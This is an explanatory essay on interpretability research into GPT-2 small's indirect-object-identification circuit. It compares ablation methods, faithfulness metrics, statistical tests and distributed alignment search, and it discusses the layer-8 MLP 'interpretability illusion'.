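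The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges matters most for testing the hypothesis. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of edges at particular token positions, but tested it by ablating nodes. A node test keeps every connection among the 26 heads, including those the hypothesis leaves out, such as a duplicate token head's influence on the name movers' keys at S2. An edge test keeps only the connections the hypothesis lists and replaces the signal on the rest. Miller and colleagues regard the edge test with separate token positions as the closest match to the hypothesis, and the median score on that test was well over 100%.

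A score above 100% means the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does. At 120%, for instance, the logit difference would be about 4.3 instead of 3.56, and the odds of "Mary" over "John" would be roughly double the full model's. The aim is to reproduce the model, and Wang and colleagues' formula counts an overshoot of 20% as an error as large as a shortfall of 20%.

An overshoot shows that the ablated connections together normally push the model away from the right answer, so the hypothesized circuit omits something that matters. Miller and colleagues do not identify these connections, but the negative name movers show how large such an effect can be. Removing these two heads from the circuit raises its logit difference in Wang and colleagues' node test from 2.62 to 4.07, which is also above the full model's. An edge-level circuit that omits some of the inputs to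 these heads could overshoot for a similar reason.

Some of these choices have a right answer. Miller and colleagues recommend that researchers ablate edges if the circuit is defined by edges, and ablate at individual token positions if the circuit specifies them. Other choices depend on what the circuit is supposed to explain. The next word should be a name in every ABC prompt, so a mean over those prompts preserves that information, while zero ablation destroys it. A circuit therefore only has to choose between names to pass under mean ablation, but under zero ablation it also has to compute that the next word should be a name. Miller and colleagues found the same dependence in small compiled models whose true circuits are known.

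### Averages and single prompts

The last row of the table concerns arithmetic alone. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts first and then computed a percentage. One could equally compute a percentage for each prompt and average those. Suppose the full model's logit differences on three prompts are 4, 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3.5, 3.5 and 1. The two methods give

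$$\frac{(3.5 + 3.5 + 1)/3}{(4 + 4 + 0.1)/3} \approx 99\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{87.5\% + 87.5\% + 1000\%}{3} \approx 392\%$$

The third prompt causes the discrepancy. The model gives the two names nearly equal probabilities there, so a moderate error by the circuit becomes a very large percentage. On prompts where the model gives the wrong name a higher probability, the denominator is negative, and a circuit that gets the answer right receives a negative score.

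The figure of 99% is also misleading, because errors of opposite sign cancel in the average. The circuit falls short of the model by 0.5 on each of two prompts and overshoots by 0.9 on the third, so its mean absolute error is 0.63, or about 23% of the model's mean of 2.7.

Miller and colleagues found this kind of cancellation in the real circuit. In the original node test, scores on single prompts had an interquartile range (the span of the middle half) of up to 50%, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences. The model's mistakes show the same gap. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* reports that the circuit reproduces 14.2% of them, or 75.1% with 63 added combinations of head and position.

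Researchers still use both ways of averaging. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) takes the mean of the fractions on single prompts, following the benchmark *MIB* (2025). *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides one mean by another, but first subtracts the score of the empty circuit, in which everything is ablated:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\emptyset)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\emptyset)]}$$

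Here $m$ is the chosen metric. For IOI, the subtraction would make little difference if the replacement values came from ABC prompts, since a model with no information about the two names should have a logit difference near zero. It would make a large difference if the values came from sentences in which the two names trade roles. The empty circuit would then score about −3.56, and a circuit with no preference between the names would count as 50% faithful. The same paper also defines completeness as the performance that remains when the circuit itself is ablated, which differs from Wang and colleagues' definition. Scores from different papers therefore can't be compared without their formulas.

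### The choice of corruption and metric

The results also depend on how experimenters corrupt the prompt. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) ran GPT-2 small on corrupted IOI sentences and restored one head at a time to its output on the uncorrupted sentence, to see which heads brought back the right answer. They corrupted the name at S2 either by replacing it with the IO name, which gives another valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer, or by adding random noise to its embedding. They counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average over all heads.

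Zhang and Nanda detected different heads with the two corruptions. With the name replacement, they detected three of the four S-inhibition heads whichever metric they used. With noise, they detected three by logit difference, but only two by the probability of IO or by KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Under noise, head 0.10 also appeared to harm performance, although Wang and colleagues had found that it helps. With both corruptions, Zhang and Nanda missed most of the name movers. They detected these when they corrupted S1 and IO instead of S2, because the experiment then traced the names themselves rather than the information about which one is repeated.

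In one experiment, they restored the output of the four S-inhibition heads in the corrupted run and scaled the result so that 0 is the corrupted logit difference and 1 the normal one. After the name replacement, the result was 1.04, so the normal output of these heads was enough to restore the right answer completely. The name movers' attention also returned nearly to normal. Wang and colleagues swapped both signals, which is almost the same experiment in reverse. Their swap changed the logit difference from 3.55 to −3.16, or about 0.95 on this scale.

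After adding noise, Zhang and Nanda recovered only 0.49. The name movers normally give 0.58 of their attention to IO, but under noise they gave 0.26 to IO and 0.21 to S1, and restoring the S-inhibition heads did not correct this. Zhang and Nanda suspect that the noise produces activations unlike any in training, and that these reach the name movers through paths that bypass the S-inhibition heads. A researcher who had used only noise might have concluded that the S-inhibition heads account for only half of the effect.

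The choice of metric determines whether negative heads can be detected. After the name replacement, the model gives the original IO name a probability of only 0.03, so a head that works against that name can lower its probability by at most 0.03. This is why negative name mover 11.10 went undetected when probability was the metric. With ABC prompts, the probability was 0.0005, and neither negative name mover was detected using probability, but both were detected using the logit difference. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend the logit difference over probability, and name replacement over noise.

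### Optimal ablation

Noise is an extreme case of a more general problem, which Li and Janson analyse in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Replacing a component's output can hurt the model's performance in two ways. It deletes the information the component carried, and the effect of this deletion is what the experimenter wants to measure. It can also insert false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If a head's output normally encodes "John" and the replacement encodes "Gary", later heads may do worse than if they had received nothing.

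Their remedy is to replace the component's output with whichever constant does the least harm. If $M_a(X)$ is the model's prediction on prompt $X$ with the component's output set to $a$, the optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \ \mathbb{E}_{X}\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_a(X),\, M(X)\big)$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance from the full model's prediction. A constant cannot carry information about the individual prompt, so deletion is complete. No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage on average. The average loss from a randomly drawn replacement is an average over the losses of fixed values, and none of those is below the loss at $a^*$.

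Li and Janson measured the damage from ablating each attention head and MLP on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation did 33% as much damage as mean ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 11% as much as zero ablation. By this measure, most of a component's apparent importance under the usual methods comes from spoofing.

The result for the whole circuit is more favourable to Wang and colleagues. Under the usual ablation methods, search algorithms find circuits with fewer edges than the manual IOI circuit and 84 to 85% less error. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size has only 29% less error. Li and Janson conclude that the manual circuit is close to optimal for its size, and that spoofing made it look worse than it was.

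This argument can support the metric or the circuit, but not both. Li and Janson assume that the manual circuit captures the important components, since people built it from a detailed understanding of the model, and they treat its good performance as evidence for optimal ablation. Someone who doubts the circuit could say that the metric is too lenient, and there is some reason to think so. Li and Janson fit the constants on IOI prompts and not on ABC prompts, so the constants can preserve the information that a name is repeated. They cannot encode which of the two names it is, so this should help the circuit only with the easier part of the task.

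*MIB* includes optimal ablation among its methods for finding circuits, but fits the constants to minimise the ordinary language modelling loss on the task rather than the distance from the full model's predictions. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* used optimal ablation and still found large disagreements between the circuit and the full model on IOI prompts.

### Statistical tests of the circuit

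A faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a comparison. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) supplied comparisons by turning the criteria into statistical tests and applying them to the IOI circuit and five others. The IOI circuit failed all three strict tests.

- **Equivalence.** The circuit and the model should each have the larger logit difference on about half of the prompts, give or take 10 percentage points. The circuit had the larger one on 24%.
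- **Independence.** With the circuit ablated, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to that of the full model. Shi and colleagues found a relation (p = 0.01), so some information relevant to the task survives outside the circuit.
- **Minimality.** Removing an edge from the circuit should matter more than removing an edge from a random path that the experimenters have added to it. Some edges did not meet this standard, and Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the circuit's edges with little effect on faithfulness.

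Only hand-built circuits fully met the ideal set by the strict tests. In a looser test, Shi and colleagues compared the IOI circuit with 100 random ones and found it significantly more faithful, even when the random circuits contained 90% of the model's edges. They conclude that circuits like this one are far from random but do not fully match the ideal.

In Miller and colleagues' edge test, the circuit exceeded the model on more than half of the prompts, whereas in Shi and colleagues' equivalence test it did so on only 24%. Both teams ablated edges, but Shi and colleagues took their settings from ACDC, an automated search method that uses values from single corrupted prompts and doesn't separate token positions. Miller and colleagues found that both choices lower the score. Whether the circuit is stronger or weaker than the model on most prompts therefore depends on which of two reasonable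 methods is used.

Shi and colleagues also found that ablating the circuit can be misleading. For IOI, ablating the entire model did less damage than ablating the circuit alone when the replacement values came from corrupted prompts, but not when they were zeros. This is probably because ablating the entire model with values from a corrupted prompt reproduces its output on that prompt, which favours neither "Mary" nor "John". If only the circuit is ablated, the rest of the model still processes the original sentence and may push the answer towards "John".

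Comparison with random circuits has since become common, but it is an easy test to pass. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and all 75 beat every random set. The required level of faithfulness matters more. In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, the IOI circuit of the normally trained model needs many more edges to get from 85–90% faithfulness to nearly 100%. A circuit that scores 87% can therefore be missing many connections, each with a small effect. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) does not assume that there is one circuit independent of the ablation method, and reports how the effect of a fixed set of heads changes from one method to another.

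### The scores and the twelve edges

Every version of Miller and colleagues' test included the S-inhibition heads, the name movers and the twelve edges between them, so differences in the score came from the other connections or the replacement values. These edges are therefore neither confirmed by an 87% score nor called into question by an overshoot. Wang and colleagues' naive circuit also kept all seven of these heads and was incomplete for other reasons, so its incompleteness is not evidence against these edges either.

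Only the experiments that removed or restored the S-inhibition heads bear on the path. Removing these heads lowers the circuit's logit difference to 0.24, so the name movers cannot select the right name from the circuit's remaining inputs alone. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' output after a name replacement brings back both the right answer and the name movers' normal attention. Both results fit the claim that the S-inhibition heads direct the name movers, but the experiments changed the heads' whole output and so do not isolate the twelve edges. The heads' direct effect on the logits is not negligible, because Wang and colleagues found S-inhibition heads among those that directly raised the logit difference once the name movers were removed.

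Some of the twelve edges may be dispensable. Shi and colleagues do not say which edges make up the removable 20%, but the four into head 9.6 are plausible candidates because that head seems to contribute little. A direct check would be to keep the rest of the edge-level circuit, ablate only these twelve edges with mean, resample and optimal replacement values in turn, and record the name movers' attention each time. None of these studies reports that experiment.

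## Patching a single direction in the residual stream

Wang and colleagues separated the position and token signals by exchanging the S-inhibition heads' whole outputs. If the position signal records only whether the repeated name came first or second, it has two possible values, and a single direction in the residual stream could hold it. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda searched for such a direction at END just after layer 8, where all four S-inhibition heads have written their output and no name mover has read it yet. Everything the first nine layers contribute at END is in the residual vector at this point, so only information stored at other positions, such as the keys at the two names, can reach the name movers without passing through it.

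### The patch and its effect on attention

Let $v$ be a vector of length 1 in the residual stream. The projection of an activation $x$ on $v$ is the number $v^\top x$, which gives how far $x$ extends in that direction. To patch from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along $v$, the experimenter runs the model on $B$, adds the difference between the two projections, and lets the later layers continue:

$$x_B^{\text{patched}} = x_B + (v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B)\,v$$

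If the projection is −3 on prompt $A$ and 5 on prompt $B$, the patch subtracts $8v$ from prompt $B$'s activation. The result has prompt $A$'s value along $v$ and prompt $B$'s values along every direction orthogonal to $v$. The same operation works for subspaces with more dimensions.

The formula for attention scores shows what the patch does to a name mover. As long as the scaling factor of the layer normalisation stays fixed, the gap between the head's score on IO and its score on S1 changes by

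$$\big(v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B\big)\cdot\frac{v^\top W_{QK}\,(x_{\text{IO}} - x_{\text{S1}})}{8}$$

The first factor is how much the two prompts differ along $v$, and the second is how strongly the head's preference responds to $v$. Both must be nonzero for $v$ to carry the position signal to the name movers. The factorization is exact only for heads 9.6 and 9.9, because layer 9 can change the residual stream before head 10.0 reads it.

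### Two ways of finding the direction

Makelov and colleagues found one candidate direction using only the second factor. They took the gradient of the name movers' score difference with respect to the residual vector at END, which is the direction in which a small step changes the difference most. The gradient also describes large changes reasonably well, because the scores are linear in the residual vector apart from the scaling factor, which varies little between prompts.

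*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* subtracts the attention score on one name position from the score on the other, in templates where the names are always the third and fifth tokens. For a single prompt, the gradient of this difference reflects both which names appear and where each one is. The conference version averages the gradient over 2,000 prompts and the three name movers, which was expected to cancel the contributions of particular names and leave the contribution of position. Subtracting by role (IO minus S) would have cancelled the position contribution too, because IO comes first in some prompts and second in others.

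They found the other candidate with distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The researcher starts with a simple account of how the model might solve the task. For IOI, this account could be "determine whether the repeated name came first or second, then output the other name". DAS then searches for a subspace in which patching has the same effect as changing a variable in that account. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes this as activation patching in a transformed basis.

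In its general form, given in *RAVEL* (2024), DAS trains an orthogonal matrix $Q$ that rotates the activation into new coordinates, and patches only the first $k$ of them. The training loss is the cross-entropy between the patched model's output and the answer that the account predicts. Makelov and colleagues used $k=1$ for their main experiments and trained on the logit difference instead:

1. Take a base prompt, such as one with "Mary and John … John", and a source prompt, such as one with "Paul and Anna … Paul".
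2. Work out which answer the base prompt should receive if it had the source's name order. The right answer in the source is the second name, so for the base it becomes "John".
3. Patch along the current $v$ from the source into the base, and adjust $v$ to raise the logit of "John" relative to "Mary".
4. Repeat with many pairs. When both prompts have the same name order, the target is the base prompt's normal answer.

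Makelov and colleagues trained on two sentence templates and tested on a third, with new names, objects and places. A few hundred training pairs were enough. In half of the training pairs, all four names were different, so copying the source's names into the base would not have helped. The training used no information about the S-inhibition heads or the name movers, apart from the choice of where to patch.

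### Two measures of success

For the tests, Makelov and colleagues patched between prompts with the same two names in opposite order. A successful patch should make the model answer "John" where it would have answered "Mary". Their main measure is the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD):

$$\text{FLDD} = 1 - \frac{\text{logit difference after the patch}}{\text{normal logit difference}}$$

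An FLDD of 0% means the patch changed nothing, 100% means the model favored neither name, and 200% means its preference reversed completely. The second measure, interchange accuracy, is the share of patched runs in which the model predicts S. Three invented prompts show how the two measures can diverge.

| Normal logit difference | After the patch | FLDD | Prefers S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2 | 150% | Yes |
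| 3 | 0.3 | 90% | No |
| 2 | 0.2 | 90% | No |

In the example, the average FLDD is 110%, but the patch changed only one answer in three. An average above 100% therefore doesn't imply that the patch succeeds more often than not, although Makelov and colleagues describe such values as a sign that it does. Interchange accuracy can also be low because a third word has the highest logit. Even without a patch, GPT-2 small gave IO a higher logit than S on about 99% of these prompts, but IO was its top prediction on only about 91%.

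Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, prefer interchange accuracy because lowering the probability of IO from 0.505 to 0.5025 would give an FLDD of about 50% without changing any prediction. Makelov and colleagues reply in effect that FLDD is more informative for a patch to a single component, because a circuit has several parts, and three components that each shift the logit difference by half would together reverse the answer. This argument does not justify a low interchange accuracy for a patch to the whole residual stream at END, which already contains all the components' contributions.

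An accuracy of 100% would be strong evidence but is rare in practice. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score on every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the account and in the network.

### The results

The queries of the three name movers have 64 dimensions each, so together they depend on a 192-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream. Each direction $v$ is the sum of a part in this subspace and a part that has no effect on any of the three queries.

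| What Makelov and colleagues patched at END after layer 8 | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Gradient direction | 111.5% | 45.1% |
| Gradient direction, readable part | 106.5% | 40.6% |
| Gradient direction, unreadable part | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| DAS direction, readable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| DAS direction, unreadable part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

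Changing one dimension out of 768 is enough to reverse the model's average preference. For comparison, patching the full residual stream, which transfers everything at END that differs between the two name orders, gives an FLDD of 123.6%. This is close to the 128% decrease, calculated from Wang and colleagues' figures, for inverting only the position signal in the four S-inhibition heads. The two studies used different templates and averaged differently, so the match is only approximate, but it suggests that these four heads supply most of the information about name order that the later layers use at END.

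Neither value is near 200%, presumably because the prompts contain the same names, which leaves the token signal unchanged.

Patching the DAS direction has a larger effect than patching the full residual stream that contains it. In a linear model, this could happen only if patching the rest of the vector partly cancelled the direction's effect. Because DAS rewards any increase in the target logit, it favours directions that exclude these opposing components. With 100 dimensions, DAS reached an FLDD of 190% and an interchange accuracy of 89%, nearly a complete reversal. A subspace that only reproduced the effect of the other name order would stay near 124% and 55%. The gradient direction is slightly closer to these values than the DAS direction on FLDD and clearly closer on interchange accuracy, although it was not trained to change the output.

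### Why the agreement matters

A direction found by DAS alone would be open to doubt because the objective depends only on the output. Training can therefore find a direction that changes the answer through a route the model doesn't normally use, and Makelov and colleagues argue that this happened in the MLP of layer 8. The gradient direction is computed from the name movers' weights and the vectors at the two names, so it shows which change at END would redirect these heads, but not whether any earlier component makes that change.

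The two directions are similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.78 (identical directions score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0). Two random directions in the residual stream would typically score about 0.03. Both vectors lie mostly in the readable space, so a stricter baseline is two random directions within that space, which would still score only about 0.07.

The readable part has 91% of the length of the DAS direction and 98% of the length of the gradient direction, compared with about half for a random vector. The squares of the two parts' lengths add up to 1, so the unreadable part of the DAS direction has 41% of its length. The way Makelov and colleagues computed the gradient direction almost guarantees its high figure. The DAS figure is more informative, because nothing in the training required the direction to be readable by these heads. The patches confirm that the DAS direction is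 mostly readable, since removing its unreadable part lowers its effect by only 13 of 141 points. Wu and colleagues object that a sound direction can fail a splitting test like this, but both directions pass it.

The agreement is mainly evidence about the name movers, which receive the signal. If the easiest way to change the answer from this location is through their queries, DAS will tend to find a direction that affects those queries, regardless of which heads write to it. Tracing the signal to the S-inhibition heads requires a separate measurement.

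### Which heads write to the direction

The residual vector is the sum of what earlier components added, so its projection on $v$ is the sum of the projections of those additions. Makelov and colleagues measured the projection of each attention head's and MLP's output at END on the DAS direction. Most projections were small. The S-inhibition heads were the only heads whose projection differed between ABB and BAB prompts.

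This result connects the output of the S-inhibition heads to the queries of the name movers. The four S-inhibition heads that Wang and colleagues identified write different values along the direction depending on the name order, the name movers' queries respond to that direction, and swapping the values reverses the model's preference. DAS also found similar directions when Makelov and colleagues trained it on only some of the S-inhibition heads, which supports the view that the heads share one signal.

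Wu and colleagues repeated the search with the same data scripts, so their results test whether the finding replicates but not whether it holds for other sentences. Interchange accuracy was about 70% for a direction trained after layer 8, compared with 11% before layer 8 and 48% at the output of that layer's attention heads. These differences show where the information enters the residual stream at END. The researchers got comparable results when they let the dimension of the subspace vary, using the Boundless DAS method from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023).

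After a patch before layer 8, heads 8.6 and 8.10 still add their normal output, which favours the original answer. The patch raises interchange accuracy only when its signal outweighs theirs, so heads 7.3 and 7.9 could contribute more than a ninth of the signal even though accuracy is only 11%.

The same problem affects Wu and colleagues' analysis of single heads. No head in layer 8 scored above 0% alone, and heads 8.6 and 8.10 together stayed below 20%. Accuracy fell most when they left either of these two out of the full set, or 7.3 or 7.9 in layer 7, so the method identifies the same four heads. But accuracy kept rising as they added the other heads of layer 8, and they conclude that all of them help carry the position information.

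Makelov and colleagues' projections suggest a narrower set of heads. Their measurement is more direct because it compares the heads' normal outputs along one fixed direction, whereas Wu and colleagues trained a new direction for every set of heads. A larger set gives the training more dimensions to exploit, and Wu and colleagues' results also varied with the order in which they added heads. But projections onto one direction would miss any position information that the remaining heads write along other directions.

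### Effects beyond the three name movers

In both the gradient and the DAS experiments, every head and MLP from layer 9 onwards can read the altered vector, so the patch is not restricted to the twelve edges. Together, the query matrices of these later heads can read the entire residual stream. Part of the vector is therefore "unreadable" only in the sense that the three name movers' queries cannot respond to it directly. Other heads can also read the part that the name movers can read. Makelov and colleagues suggest that the DAS direction has a greater effect than the gradient direction because it also influences heads such as the backup name movers.

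Wu and colleagues came closer to isolating the receivers by training directions on the queries of the heads in layer 9. Leaving out head 9.9 reduced accuracy most, which fits the path patching evidence that this head depends strongly on the S-inhibition signal. They also trained DAS to transfer the IO name itself through the layer-9 heads' value outputs. Head 9.9 again mattered most but scored 0% alone, and they needed up to 11 of the 12 heads to get near the maximum. More heads may therefore help copy the name than Wang and colleagues' circuit includes, although the all-or-nothing measure probably exaggerates how many.

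### What "first or second" might mean

Like Wang and colleagues' swaps, these patches cannot distinguish the effect of name order from that of the distance between S1 and S2, because any quantity that differs between ABB and BAB prompts would produce the same result. Finding a single effective direction doesn't distinguish them either, because a distance and a two-valued signal can both vary along a line, and the experiments sampled only two points on that line.

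An early DAS result gives another reason for caution. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* reports a subspace that perfectly matched a binary variable for whether one word entails another. When the researchers examined it more closely, they could decompose it into representations of the individual words. Even a perfect match to a binary variable therefore doesn't rule out more detailed content, and the match for name order is well short of perfect.

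Within IOI prompts, the direction is active at words that predict a repeated name. Makelov and colleagues also took a first look at ordinary text. They searched a sample of web text for passages where the activation was especially high or low, removed the direction there, and recorded how the name movers' attention and the predicted probabilities changed. Because they selected passages from the extremes, these cases can illustrate what the direction does in other contexts but can't show how often the model uses it.

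Longer passages would distinguish a two-valued signal from one that encodes distance. If the opening clause had three names, a two-valued signal could not identify the repeated one, but a distance could. Adding words between S1 and S2 should shift the projection on $v$ only if the signal encodes distance.

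## The misleading direction in the layer-8 MLP

Makelov and colleagues ran the same search at a second location at END, the hidden layer of the layer-8 MLP. Distributed alignment search (DAS) found a direction there too, and patching along it moved the model's answer as a change of name order should. Patching the entire hidden layer, however, does not have this effect. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* calls this an interpretability illusion. Other researchers dispute that label, mostly because they disagree about what a successful patch can prove.

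### The direction and its numbers

Each MLP in GPT-2 small multiplies the residual vector by an input matrix to get 3,072 hidden activations and applies a nonlinear function, GELU, to each. It then multiplies the result by an output matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ to get 768 numbers, which it adds to the residual stream. The layer-8 MLP comes after all four S-inhibition heads and before the name movers, so it could in principle relay the signal between them. Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

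$W_{\text{out}}$ maps 3,072 hidden activations to 768 outputs, so its nullspace, the set of vectors it maps to zero, has at least 2,304 dimensions, or three quarters of the hidden layer's dimensions. The hidden activations reach the rest of the model only through $W_{\text{out}}$, so a change within the nullspace doesn't affect the rest of the model. Makelov and colleagues split the direction into a part inside the nullspace and a part orthogonal to it, and patched along each. The table gives the fractional logit difference decrease (FLDD) and the interchange accuracy.

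| Patched at END in the layer-8 MLP | FLDD | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its part outside the nullspace | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its part inside the nullspace | 0% | 0.0% |
| All 3,072 hidden activations | −8% | 0.0% |

Patching along the direction removes 47% of the model's preference for the right name. Patching all the hidden activations, which transfers everything along that direction and more, makes the preference slightly stronger. Removing a part of the direction that provably cannot affect the output shrinks the effect from 47 to 14 percentage points. These results would not make sense if the MLP simply held the order of the names along this direction.

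### How the patch creates its own effect

Patching a direction has an effect only if the projection onto it differs between the two prompts and the output depends on that projection. These properties can come from two unrelated directions, although one would expect them to come from a single feature.

Let $d$ be a vector of length 1 in the nullspace of $W_{\text{out}}$ whose projection depends on name order. Makelov and colleagues call such a direction causally disconnected. Let $m$ be a vector of length 1, orthogonal to $d$, whose projection is the same on every prompt but which would change the answer if something altered it. They call this direction dormant. Now combine the two:

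$$v = \frac{d + m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Suppose the experimenter patches from prompt $A$ into prompt $B$ along $v$. The projections on $m$ are equal, so only $d$ contributes to the difference between the prompts. Writing $\Delta = d^\top x_A - d^\top x_B$,

$$v^\top x_A - v^\top x_B = \frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The patch adds this amount of $v$ to the activation. Since $W_{\text{out}}\,d = 0$, the MLP's output changes by

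$$\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt{2}}\,W_{\text{out}}\,v = \frac{\Delta}{2}\,W_{\text{out}}\,m$$

The disconnected direction $d$ determines how large the change is, and the dormant direction $m$ determines what it does. Patching along $d$ alone has no effect because the output matrix removes the change. Patching along $m$ alone has no effect because there is no difference to transfer. Patching both at full strength, as happens when the experimenter replaces the entire hidden layer, also has no effect.

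The equal weights are the best choice for an optimiser. With $v = d\cos\alpha + m\sin\alpha$, the change along $m$ is $\Delta\cos\alpha\sin\alpha$, which is largest at 45 degrees, where each part has length 0.71. In the direction that DAS found, the nullspace part has length 0.65 and the other part 0.75.

The second part is not perfectly dormant, since patching along it alone gives an FLDD of 13.5%. A rough estimate from the published figures assumes that the logit difference changes in proportion to the change in the MLP's output, and that both parts are scaled to length 1 when patched alone. Under these assumptions, the hidden activations would differ about six times as much between the two name orders along the nullspace part as along the other part, and about 39 of the 47 points would come from variation that the model normally discards.

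### A network with three units

Makelov and colleagues illustrate the effect with a network that copies a number. It multiplies the input $x$ by the weights $(1,0,1)$ to get three hidden units, and combines these with the weights $(0,2,1)$:

$$x \;\mapsto\; h = (x,\,0,\,x) \;\mapsto\; y = 0\cdot x + 2\cdot 0 + 1\cdot x = x$$

The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is disconnected. The second is always zero but has an output weight of 2, so it is dormant. The third carries the value. Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in activations from a run with input 5.

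| Patched | Hidden units afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$ | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

For the last row, the projections of the two runs on the direction are $1/\sqrt{2}$ and $5/\sqrt{2}$. The patch adds the difference, $4/\sqrt{2}$, times the direction, for a vector of $(2,2,0)$. The second unit now has the value 2 and contributes 4 to the output, while the third still contributes 1. The total is the same as patching the third unit would give, although this patch does not change that unit.

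In GPT-2 small, the first two units correspond to the hidden layer of the MLP, and the third to the residual stream that bypasses it. This is why replacing the whole MLP resembles replacing the first and second units together. The comparison also suggests that the patch in GPT-2 small gets only about halfway because the S-inhibition heads' original signal is still in the residual stream, and the MLP has to outweigh it.

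### Evidence that GPT-2 small behaves this way

If this explanation is right, the patch should make the MLP write something that it normally doesn't. Makelov and colleagues measured the MLP's output along the gradient direction, which shows how strongly a change at END would shift the name movers' attention. On unpatched prompts, the output depended only weakly on name order. After the patch, the dependence was strong and had the opposite sign. The patched MLP writes approximately along the residual-stream direction that the S-inhibition heads normally write to, so the patch makes the MLP imitate their signal.

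A one-dimensional search might miss a richer representation in the same layer, so the test was repeated with a trained 100-dimensional subspace of the hidden layer. Patching this subspace gave an FLDD of 62% and an interchange accuracy of 13%. Each of the 100 vectors was then split into its two parts, and the 200-dimensional space spanned by these parts was patched instead. This space contains the original one, yet the FLDD fell to 17% and the accuracy to 2%. Patching the larger space transfers the disconnected variation separately, so this variation can no longer produce an effect. The same procedure in the residual stream, with the split based on the query matrix of head 9.9, left the results almost unchanged, with an FLDD of 200% and an accuracy of 86%.

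The most revealing control used a random MLP. Makelov and colleagues drew its weights and biases at random, scaled so that the size of its output matched the real MLP's. They trained DAS on its hidden activations and added the difference between its patched and unpatched outputs to the real MLP's output. The resulting direction reduced the logit difference even more than the original direction had. A random MLP cannot have learned to represent the order of names, so the success of such a patch is weak evidence of what an MLP has learned.

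There is also a general reason to expect such directions. Suppose a direction $r$ in the residual stream carries a two-valued feature past an MLP.

- **A dormant direction exists** because $W_{\text{out}}$ has full rank. For any $r$, some hidden vector $u$ satisfies $W_{\text{out}}\,u = r$, so a change along $u$ makes the MLP write along $r$.
- **A disconnected direction exists** if the feature survives GELU and projection onto the nullspace. The MLP's input contains the feature, so the hidden activations before GELU separate its two values. On web text, inner products between differences of activations before GELU predicted the same products after GELU and projection, with a linear fit explaining around 80% of the variance or more in every layer but the first.

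By this argument, the direction's effect depends on the MLP's position between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Consistent with this, when Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in each layer, the effect was greatest in layer 8 and also high in the neighbouring layers, where some S-inhibition heads have already written or some name movers have yet to read.

Overfitting is a less likely explanation, because the test again used unseen sentences and names. Training on only two names did cause overfitting, but the effects in layers far from layer 8 stayed small.

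### The case for calling it an illusion

Calling an explanation illusory requires some idea of the true one. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of a true mechanistic explanation, and they base their case on five premises.

1. The patch depends on a large component that cannot affect the model's output.
2. The layer-8 MLP as a whole contributes little to the task.
3. The direction exists because of where the MLP is, whatever its weights.
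4. Circuits for narrow tasks are sparse, so it would be surprising if every MLP between two communicating components took part.
5. Attention heads and MLPs are meaningful units for an explanation.

The second premise does not settle the matter, because the MLP could contain two subspaces that both carry name order and cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues concede this, and show that their own account can be rewritten in that form. Take the sum and the difference of the two directions:

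$$p = \frac{d+m}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad q = \frac{d-m}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Patching along $p$ changes the MLP's output by $+\tfrac{\Delta}{2}W_{\text{out}}\,m$, and patching along $q$ changes it by $-\tfrac{\Delta}{2}W_{\text{out}}\,m$. Patching along both leaves the output unchanged. One can describe the MLP as containing no representation that the model uses, or as containing two that the patch has separated. Both descriptions predict the same result for every patch in the table.

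Makelov and colleagues consider the second description less likely, partly because strong features that cancel almost exactly should be rare. This argument is weaker than it looks, mainly because the cancellation of $p$ and $q$ follows from the definitions whenever a disconnected and a dormant direction exist. Cancellation also occurs between whole components in the circuit, where the negative name movers oppose the name movers.

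The comparison with random weights is a better argument. If cancelling pairs also appear in an untrained MLP, finding one in the trained MLP is no evidence that training produced it. The pair may still have a function in the trained model, but the reason for believing so is gone.

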